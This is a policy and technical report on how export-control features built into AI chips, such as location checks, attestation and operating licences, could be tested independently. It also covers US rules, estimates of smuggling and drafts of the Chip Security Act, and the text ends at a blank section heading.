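# Verifying export controls built into AI chips: technical tests, standards bodies and allied rules

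## Background: AI chip export controls and who could check them

Under US export controls on AI chips, a company needs a government licence to send the most capable processors for training and running AI models to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which mainly target China. A licence governs a sale, but chips can change hands many times afterwards. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed building features into the chips to help enforce the rules after the sale. Before a government relies on such a feature, someone other than its maker must be able to check whether it works.

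### What the controls restrict

BIS introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a chip is controlled depends largely on its performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, but US law still applies to them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that chips above the thresholds need a licence if they contain American components or if their makers used American tools or software.

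BIS previously presumed that it would deny licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, meaning a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, the exporter must show that its sales to China are no more than half its US sales of the same product, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips.

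Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered as well as on the destination. Since November 2023, a buyer in Singapore whose parent is headquartered in China has also needed a licence, a requirement BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Renting was long an exception. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a third country that it could not lawfully import.

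BIS narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 570 chips rated at 21,000 each, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In the same rule, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (an exported chip reaching a place or user that its authorisation does not allow). Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are excluded from these requirements. Two identical chips in neighbouring racks in Malaysia can therefore have different legal standing, depending on who owns them and who rents them, so proof of a chip's location only partly establishes its legal standing.

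### How BIS enforces the rules, and where its view ends

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diverted chips. BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures, and its officials visit some buyers abroad to carry out end-use checks. Feldgoise thinks the realistic goal is to break up large smuggling rings, since no enforcement system could stop every smuggled chip.

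Smugglers can defeat each of these methods cheaply. Exporters screen buyers against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations, but CNAS notes that a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS also describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy visiting inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In a scheme alleged in a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already on its way to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

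BIS is also short of money. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not close the gap. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines for violations are rising while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

The sales chain makes all of this harder. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, and others from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Others buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than end customers. There are only a few large distributors but many resellers, which are often small and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a reseller takes over unless they had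 "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. An exporter that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but to prove a violation BIS may need company records and site visits in another country, which generally require that country's help. Checking paperwork therefore works best for direct sales, where diversion is already easiest to trace.

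### How many chips smugglers move

Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two published figures are close to that number, but they count different things. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 466,000 physical chips. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000 "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total computing power as the smuggled chips. The table gives these estimates and an earlier one from CNAS (2025), with the 90 percent ranges that Epoch AI reports.

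| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 663,000 H100-equivalents | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

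The agreement between the medians is weaker support than it looks, because two of the three models draw on the CNAS model. ChinaTalk started from its figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of its method.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, discounted the list for claims that may be false or overstated, and scaled it up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by a guess at each seller's volume, which gave a median of about 700,000.

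The listed allegations total roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro indictment and reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors value the diverted servers at $2.5 billion but state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China.

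The bigger unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The true total would be 1.25 times the detected amount if 80 percent were detected, and 10 times if only 10 percent were. The 25 percent figure relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

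Trade and procurement records help only a little. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the non-profit C4ADS, used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. These amounts are tiny compared with the estimates, but Kondi counted only chips that the documents named outright. National trade totals suggest much more smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, so the gap is suggestive at most. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but any more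 precise figure depends on assumptions about smuggling that nobody has observed.

### What a chip could do about it

A hardware-level control is a feature in a chip, its firmware or its server that helps enforce an export rule after sale. CNAS uses the broader term "hardware-enabled mechanism". The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks, uses its own legal term, "chip security mechanism". Proposals for such controls have three separate aims.

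Controls built into chips have three aims. The first is to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. The second is to limit what a chip can do. CNAS describes a cap on fast communication between chips, which would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them to train a very large model. It also describes a licence that is used up as the chip calculates, so that the chip slows down or stops unless somebody renews the licence. The third is to report how a chip is used, for instance how much computation a customer has run, ideally without exposing the customer's code or data.

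These aims call for different tests because the features fail in different ways. A broken location check produces a false record. A broken limit can leave a smuggler's chip unrestricted or shut down a lawful customer's data centre, and a badly designed reporting feature can leak trade secrets. Phones and game consoles already carry comparable features, but CNAS cautions that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device. All three kinds of chip feature could face such an attacker, because a smuggler has the chip in hand and may have a state's backing.

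### Firmware, keys, roots of trust and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls such things as its clock speed, memory and links to other chips. The maker can update it after sale, so it can add a location check to chips that customers already own. An update may also change the behavior of a chip that has already passed a test. An owner who could load altered firmware could remove the location check, so modern chips run only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature.

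A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, while anyone may have the public key. The chip combines a message with its private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed the message since, but they cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. The private key must stay inside the chip because anyone who extracts it can sign messages as that chip from any computer.

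The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and that its other security checks depend on. When the chip powers on, code fixed in the silicon runs first and checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. That piece checks the next, and so on until the chip is running. Nothing checks the root itself, and a flaw there undermines every later step. The maker often cannot fix such a flaw with an update, because the code is part of the physical chip.

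Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint together with the random number, and sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's record of genuine chips and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. CNAS reports that Google uses hardware of this kind to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A valid attestation does not show whether the approved firmware has flaws or, by itself, where the chip is. The timed location checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe build on attestation. They use the signature to establish which chip replied and the delay to calculate the farthest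 away it could have been.

### Who could check, and what their word is worth

The chip designer knows the most about a feature because it writes the firmware and usually controls the keys that sign it, but it also earns money from the sale. The exporter, which may be the designer, a server builder or a distributor, applies for the licence and is responsible for what the application states. The regulator, here BIS, decides what evidence to accept.

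The other parties exist so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes technical specifications and test methods. An accredited laboratory, which an accreditation body has formally assessed as competent, runs the tests. A certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate. A field auditor inspects the data centre, in person or remotely, once the chips are running. Avellar and Grunewald propose using independent auditors with BIS accreditation for this role, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

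Much of the evidence about installed chips currently comes from the seller. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where those chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

The claim that a chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, taken from the January 2026 rule, shows how the kinds of evidence differ. The exporter first gives the figure in its licence application, which is a vendor's statement. The exporter has good information about the chip but also a reason to understate the figure, so the statement's credibility depends on the exporter's reputation and the penalty for lying.

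A laboratory with no stake in the sale then picks sample chips from the batch and measures them. The result covers only those samples, with the firmware installed at the time of the test. If firmware alone limits the bandwidth, a later update could raise it, and a speed measurement would not reveal that risk.

A certification body reviews the laboratory's report without taking new measurements. It checks that the method was sound and that the results meet a published requirement, then issues a certificate stating which version of the product passed. This lets a customer or a foreign government rely on work it did not observe, though the certificate will include any mistake that both the laboratory and the reviewer missed.

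A certification can be issued without this review. Under the January rule, BIS has the laboratory certify its own findings, and the exporter sends the certification to the agency. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no stake in the deal and the necessary expertise. It does not have to be accredited, and no separate body reviews its findings.

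## Turning a legal requirement into a claim that can be tested

The January 2026 rule sets a numerical limit on memory bandwidth, so a laboratory can measure whether a chip is above or below it. The main requirement of the Chip Security Act has no numerical limit. Successive drafts have called for "location verification" and then "reliable verification". A laboratory could not work out from either phrase what to measure or which results count as failures, so someone has to settle those details before a product can be tested against the law.

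### How the wording changed

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. An exporter with "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it, would have had to report this promptly.

A redlined draft from July 2025 in the U.S. House of Representatives extended the deadline to one year and changed chips "outfitted with" a mechanism to chips "secured by" one. A chip outfitted with a mechanism presumably contains it, but a chip could be secured by an inspector's visits without containing anything new. An August amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) kept the original aim of a mechanism that "permits location verification".

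The House Foreign Affairs Committee then changed the aim. Its version, which it passed 42–0 on 26 March 2026 according to American Compass, required the mechanism to provide, "to the maximum extent practicable", "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original and finds that several other deadlines had also doubled.

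Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered another version on 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). This version omits the phrase about practicability. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. The requirement would then apply only "to the extent consistent with" the department's recommendations, so cautious recommendations would produce a weak requirement.

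| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What they must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's report recommends |
| Reports of failure or tampering | Required | Required | Optional for Commerce |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
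| Requiring stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The later drafts also require less. Suppose a buyer moves chips from a licensed site in Malaysia to an unlicensed one in Indonesia. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter who learns that the chips have left the licensed site must report it. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. Unless Commerce names Indonesia, a mechanism could miss this move and still meet the requirement, even if the move broke the terms of the licence.

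The Act's route into law has been the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, relayed reports that the Senate's version would include it. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A senior House Republican released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December 2026. It was then still a bill, and the House could vote on it within days.

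*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the bill's chip-tracking part only as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Four days earlier, Faisal described it as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still allows either mechanism. Negotiators may have changed the deadlines, definitions or exceptions in the June text, so anyone writing a test should work from the December text.

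### What would count as a mechanism

The June amendment lists four kinds of chip security mechanism:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also find that the US company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
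- Ping-based location verification, in which a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) times a chip's reply.
- Any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are a company's own statements about its stock, unrelated to the signed statements that a chip produces. Commerce could also require different mechanisms by region and by company. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, wants every exported chip to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Under the June wording, a chip could comply without a tag if someone periodically visited the data centre and counted the chips.

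Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and an operator who knows the date of a visit can arrange what the auditor will see. The smuggler who showed 2,400 chips to inspectors before shipping them to China would have passed a periodic audit.

The drafts also differ on what should trigger a report. In May 2025 the trigger was credible information that something had gone wrong. In the 2026 texts it is the mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip. This is much broader because it covers a chip that stops replying, even if there is no information about where it went. Exporters would first get "reasonable time" to investigate or repair a fault. Evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location, would also trigger a report. Under the June wording, however, Commerce "may" include this reporting duty in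 its final rule but would not have to.

Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, Commerce would assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms. It would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on performance, any vulnerabilities they might introduce and the cost of defeating them at scale. It could then require the stronger mechanisms within two more years. Rehman therefore puts the worst case at about four years after the Act passes.

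The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), or location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The same clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, so the Act would neither require nor prohibit a kill switch. The limit on hardware changes matters more for testing, because if the first location checks have to run on existing chip designs, they will depend on whatever root of trust those designs already have.

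### Why "reliable" and "practicable" cannot be tested yet

The chip industry's public and private statements about feasibility seem to conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both remarks and says Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

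Both remarks could be true, because nobody had said how well the tracking must work. Telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or Germany is fairly easy if its owner cooperates. Catching an owner who is trying to deceive the check with a state's help is much harder. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that industry groups have asked for a review of technical feasibility and standardisation before any mandate. Avellar and Grunewald list methods that they think governments could implement in about a year, which would fit the Act's deadline. But a method that is ready in a year could still be too weak, so a feasibility review also needs a required level of performance.

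At least four things are missing, including a threat model, which states who might attack the mechanism and with what access, skill and money. A location check that reliably detects a reseller shipping servers to China could be useless against a laboratory that can extract a chip's private key. The June amendment mentions threat models only in the later assessment, as research that Commerce should support "where necessary". The first mechanisms are due a year before that assessment. Commerce could include a threat model in its 210-day report, but no clause requires it to.

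A second gap concerns two error rates, the share of smuggled chips that a check misses and the share of other chips that it wrongly flags. Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them. A check that catches 90 percent of the smuggled chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 900 smuggled chips and 990 legitimate ones, so more than half of BIS's leads would be false. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, there would be 99 false leads. Both checks could be described as catching 90 percent of smuggled chips, but an agency with few investigators could use only the one with fewer false alarms.

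Coverage matters just as much. If only half of the exported chips run the firmware that performs the check, the same mechanism catches 450 of the 1,000 smuggled chips, assuming that smugglers choose at random. It would catch fewer if smugglers favored unchecked chips, as they would have every reason to do.

The last gap is the time limit. A weekly check and a yearly audit might both detect every missing chip, but a smuggler could use the hardware for nearly a year before the audit. The June amendment sets no interval for its "periodic" audits and does not define a "reasonable time" for repairs.

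Whether a mechanism is "practicable" depends on all of these choices. A mechanism may be affordable at a 90 percent detection rate but too expensive at 99.9 percent, so it makes little sense to ask whether verification is practicable before deciding how reliable it has to be. The March and June texts also refer to techniques that are feasible "on such date of enactment", so on a plain reading, a technique that becomes feasible a few months later would have to wait for the assessment of stronger mechanisms.

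Commerce would have little time to settle any of this. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, the report is due in July 2027, the proposed regulations in September and the final rule in December. That leaves 95 days between the proposed and final rules for public comments and revisions.

### Four criteria and one rewritten claim

Feldgoise and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue, as Tavenner reports, that an effective location check must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They applied these criteria to physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

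CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. That is stricter than the June amendment, under which Commerce could accept a company's statement about its own inventory.

A reviewer has to define each criterion before using it in a test. Under one reasonable set of definitions, a check is verifiable if someone other than the maker can confirm its result from the evidence. It is accurate if its result is rarely wrong when nobody is interfering, and secure if interference doesn't make the result wrong. It is repeatable if a regulator has the resources to keep running it on the same chips for as long as the licence matters.

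Take the sales claim "the chip can prove its location". It leaves open which chips and firmware it covers, how precise the location is, who has to be convinced and what happens if a chip never replies. A version that a laboratory could test might read as follows:

> Every model M chip running firmware version 4.2 shows BIS once a week that it is within 500 kilometres of its licensed data centre near Kuala Lumpur. In ordinary use, the check accepts fewer than 1 in 100 chips outside that circle and rejects fewer than 1 in 1,000 inside it. An operator who controls the server's software, can open the server and has $1 million to spend cannot make a chip outside the circle pass. At least 99 percent of installed chips reply each week, and BIS learns of any chip that has gone 21 days without passing.

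The numbers are invented because no draft of the Act gives any. They make the claim testable because each can be wrong.

| Criterion | The product passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | An outside auditor recalculates every result from the signed replies and timings, and finds every record that the tester has secretly altered | The auditor must take any step on the maker's word |
| Accurate | None of 299 checks on chips outside the circle is accepted, and none of 2,995 checks on chips inside it is rejected | Either set contains an error |
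| Secure | An independent team with the stated access and budget cannot get a chip outside the circle accepted | The team succeeds and can do it again |
| Repeatable | In a six-month trial, at least 99 percent of chips reply each week and BIS hears of every silent chip by day 21 | Too few reply, or a silent chip goes unreported |

The sample size depends on the error rate that the laboratory needs to rule out. If the check wrongly accepted 1 in 100 of the chips it should reject, the chance of seeing no such error in 299 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or about 5 percent. A laboratory that sees no errors in 299 trials can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times as many trials. A laboratory could allow a few errors if it ran more trials. The trials also have to be varied, because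 299 checks on one chip over one network connection would provide little evidence about other chips elsewhere.

No similar calculation works for security, because attackers do not pick their methods at random. A team's failure shows only that this team, with this budget, did not find a way in. If an attack costs $1 million to develop but is software that the attacker can copy, it works out at about $420 per chip for a shipment of 2,400. A maker should therefore state the cost of defeating the check for a whole shipment as well as for one chip.

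The choice of circle determines which legal requirement the claim can test. A circle with a 500-kilometre radius around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore but stays well clear of China. It would suit the 2026 wording, which is about diversion to destinations of concern, but a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore would pass every weekly check. The May 2025 wording required a chip to be where its licence said, so testing it would take a much smaller circle or a physical inspection.

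The 21 days allow for a week between checks and two weeks for repairs, so a smuggler who moved a chip just after it passed could have three weeks before anyone noticed. The claim specifies a firmware version because a later update could change the result.

A reviewer can rewrite the claim for a physical inspection in the same way, so that "secure" means the inspector can tell real servers from replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

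### What a location claim leaves out

A chip can pass all of these tests while being used by a company that could not lawfully have bought it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for a US company or be part of a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, stresses that a ping-based check confirms only a chip's approximate region and does not reveal its models, data or computations. This protects customers' privacy, as the group says, but it also means that a regulator cannot learn from the check what the chip is doing.

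Under the US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, whether a data centre exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP depends on who rents its chips. A data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 chips, each rated at 21,000 TPP, would provide 10.5 million TPP if it rented 500 of them to a Chinese company, which is under the threshold. If it rented 600, it would provide 12.6 million TPP and exceed the threshold. Every location check would give the same result in both cases, because the chips would not have moved.

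To check compliance with this rule, a reviewer would need the data centre's contracts, records of who owns each customer and logs of how much computing each one received. The reviewer would also need evidence of what the exporter knew, which chip measurements cannot provide. Shell companies make ownership records as unreliable here as in ordinary export screening. The rule counts computing capacity, so even a perfect customer list would not show whether a customer was training a military model or running an online shop.

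Location evidence can still help in such a review, because an auditor who reads a data centre's logs needs to know that the chips in the logs are the ones in the building.

The drafts treat diversion and access separately. In the June amendment, Commerce's first study covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the December defence bill would address access by making Commerce issue a licence requirement. A company that wanted to show compliance with both would need a second claim, for instance that its data centre provides no more than 12 million TPP to customers headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo. An auditor would test that claim against contracts and usage logs.

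## Choosing a mechanism: which control technologies are ready

A testable claim is only useful if some technology can meet it. The drafts of the Chip Security Act leave most of the choice of technology to the Commerce Department. The candidates range from tracking devices already on sale to secure enclosures for AI chips that nobody has built yet.

### A readiness scale

Five steps describe how far a technology has come:

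- Idea: someone has published a design, but no working version exists.
- Laboratory prototype: someone has built a working version and shown it running.
- Shipped for another purpose: customers already own products that do the job for commercial reasons.
- Used for export control: a regulator or exporter relies on it to check or enforce an export rule.
- Independently evaluated for export control: someone with no stake in the sale has tested it against a stated threat model and published the result.

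A technology can skip a step, and a regulator can rely on a technology that nobody has evaluated. Commercial success is also weaker evidence of readiness than it seems. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users, whereas these controls have to work when the user is the attacker.

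The table draws partly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms. Some technologies appear at two steps because a simple version is already on the market, but the version that could resist a smuggler has only been proposed.

| Technology | Place on the scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Used for export control | BIS officials visit some foreign buyers |
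| Shipment trackers | Used for export control | US authorities have hidden them in some server shipments |
| Ping-based location verification | Entering use for export control | Avellar and Grunewald report a basic prototype on Nvidia's H100; in November 2026 Nvidia told some foreign cloud companies to use its location software |
| Attestation | Shipped for another purpose | The H100 has it, for protecting cloud customers' data |
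| Location from network connections | Shipped for another purpose | Companies sell databases that match internet addresses to places |
| Satellite positioning | Shipped for another purpose | Phones and vehicles have it; AI servers would need receivers and antennas |
| Licences to keep running | Simple form shipped for another purpose; tamper-resistant form an idea | Intel sells licences that unlock processor features |
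| Limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth | Uniform speed cap used for export control; limit on cluster size an idea | Nvidia sold slowed chips in China; Ansari rates chip-level cluster limits "speculative" |
| Workload metering | Counters shipped for another purpose; tamper-resistant meter an idea | The H100 counts operations and data transfers, but its counters were not built to resist the owner |
| FlexHEG (programmable guarantees in a secure enclosure) | Idea | Published designs and a prototype of one power-measuring part |

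No mechanism has reached the last step. The surveys that rate these technologies rely on published literature, interviews and judgement. Avellar and Grunewald state that their own effectiveness ratings are not based on empirical testing.

### Finding a chip without timing its replies

Ping-based verification has had the most attention, but there are three other ways to locate a chip or a shipment.

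A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timed signals of several satellites. Receivers are cheap, but AI servers sit indoors, so O'Gara and colleagues expect that owners or users would have to set up antennas. The server might also need a secure clock to prevent anyone from passing off a recorded signal as current. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon recalls a 2020 analysis which found that adding location tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Much of the increase came from the secure rooms needed for final programming and testing. A few dollars would add little to the price of an AI chip, which is about $30,000.

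The bigger problem is that the chip's owner physically controls the antenna and cable, and therefore what reaches the receiver. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. Europe's Galileo system now offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, which are harder to fake. But authentication shows only that a satellite sent the message, and the antenna that picked it up could still be far from the chip.

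Network-based positioning estimates a chip's location from the internet address it reports from. The verifier looks up the address in a database, traces the route that messages take and may ask the internet provider where its customer is. This needs little more than reporting software and some cooperation from providers. However, the owner runs the data centre's network and can route its traffic through equipment in another country, so the address points there instead. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat network data as a supplement to other checks. Such data is probably most useful for generating leads, such as when a chip licensed for Malaysia starts reporting from an address elsewhere.

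In an interview with Semiconductor Engineering, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a related method that doesn't locate chips. Systems regularly contact their neighbours, so the others can detect when one leaves. This could reveal the theft of a few servers, but it would be much less effective against the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China, because systems that move together can still contact their neighbours.

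Shipment trackers cover the time in transit, which ping-based checks miss because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a server. The simplest version is the carrier's own tracking number, which Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing with the licence, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. A stronger version is a battery-powered device in the packaging or the server. Neither requires new technology. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed such devices in some shipments of AI servers at high risk of diversion, and that some resellers had found and removed them. A tracker follows the box or server that holds it, so a recipient who finds it can leave it behind and send the chips elsewhere. Trackers therefore suit secret investigations of suspect shipments better than a routine requirement that every buyer knows about.

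### Licences that a chip needs in order to keep running

BIS can use a location check to learn that a chip has gone missing. An operating licence, a short signed file that allows a chip to do a set amount of work, would make the missing chip less useful. This licence is separate from the export licence that BIS issues.

O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts: the licence, a meter and a throttle. The issuer writes the chip's identity number, a licence number and an amount of work into the licence file and signs it. The chip checks the signature against a public key held in memory that nobody can rewrite. It rejects a licence made out to another chip, or one whose number shows that it is old. The meter counts the chip's work. Once the chip uses up its allowance, the throttle slows or stops it until a new licence arrives. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which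 a chip with an expired licence would keep only 1 percent of its performance.

Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock features of Intel's processors, shows that the basic idea works commercially. But Intel can sue a business customer who cheats, and that threat means little to someone in China who buys from a smuggler. An export-control version would need a meter, a throttle and a memory that all keep working even though the owner has the chip in hand and can spend months trying to disable them without anyone noticing.

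*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a firmware update might add a simple licence check to existing chips. The check would be only as secure as the hardware already there. For future chips, Petrie has designed small security blocks that each control an essential part of the chip's circuitry. Ansari reports that each block would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even if each block doubled in size, the total would be only 1 percent of the chip, so the design effort is probably a bigger obstacle than the space.

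Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is an example of a restriction that failed. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect the calculations used to mine the currency Ethereum and run them at about half speed. The company wanted to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. It said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. A month later Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it. Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards in May 2021, but a year later widely available mining software ran restricted cards at full speed.

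The comparison is imperfect because these were consumer cards and evading the limit carried no criminal penalty. But the miners were commercial users without a state's backing, and the limiter came from the company that designed the chip. Once one group had written software to evade it, every other owner could download that software. A maker that offers a use restriction for export control should be able to explain what would prevent a repeat, including a mistake in its own updates.

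Licences also raise a political problem, because an issuer can stop a chip, after a delay, by refusing to renew its licence. CNAS says that licensing need not give anyone the power to switch off a chip at will, and suggests that issuing a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification adds little for hackers to attack, whereas a remote shutdown feature could let an untrusted party disable chips. Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another country's control over their computing.

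### Limits on links between chips

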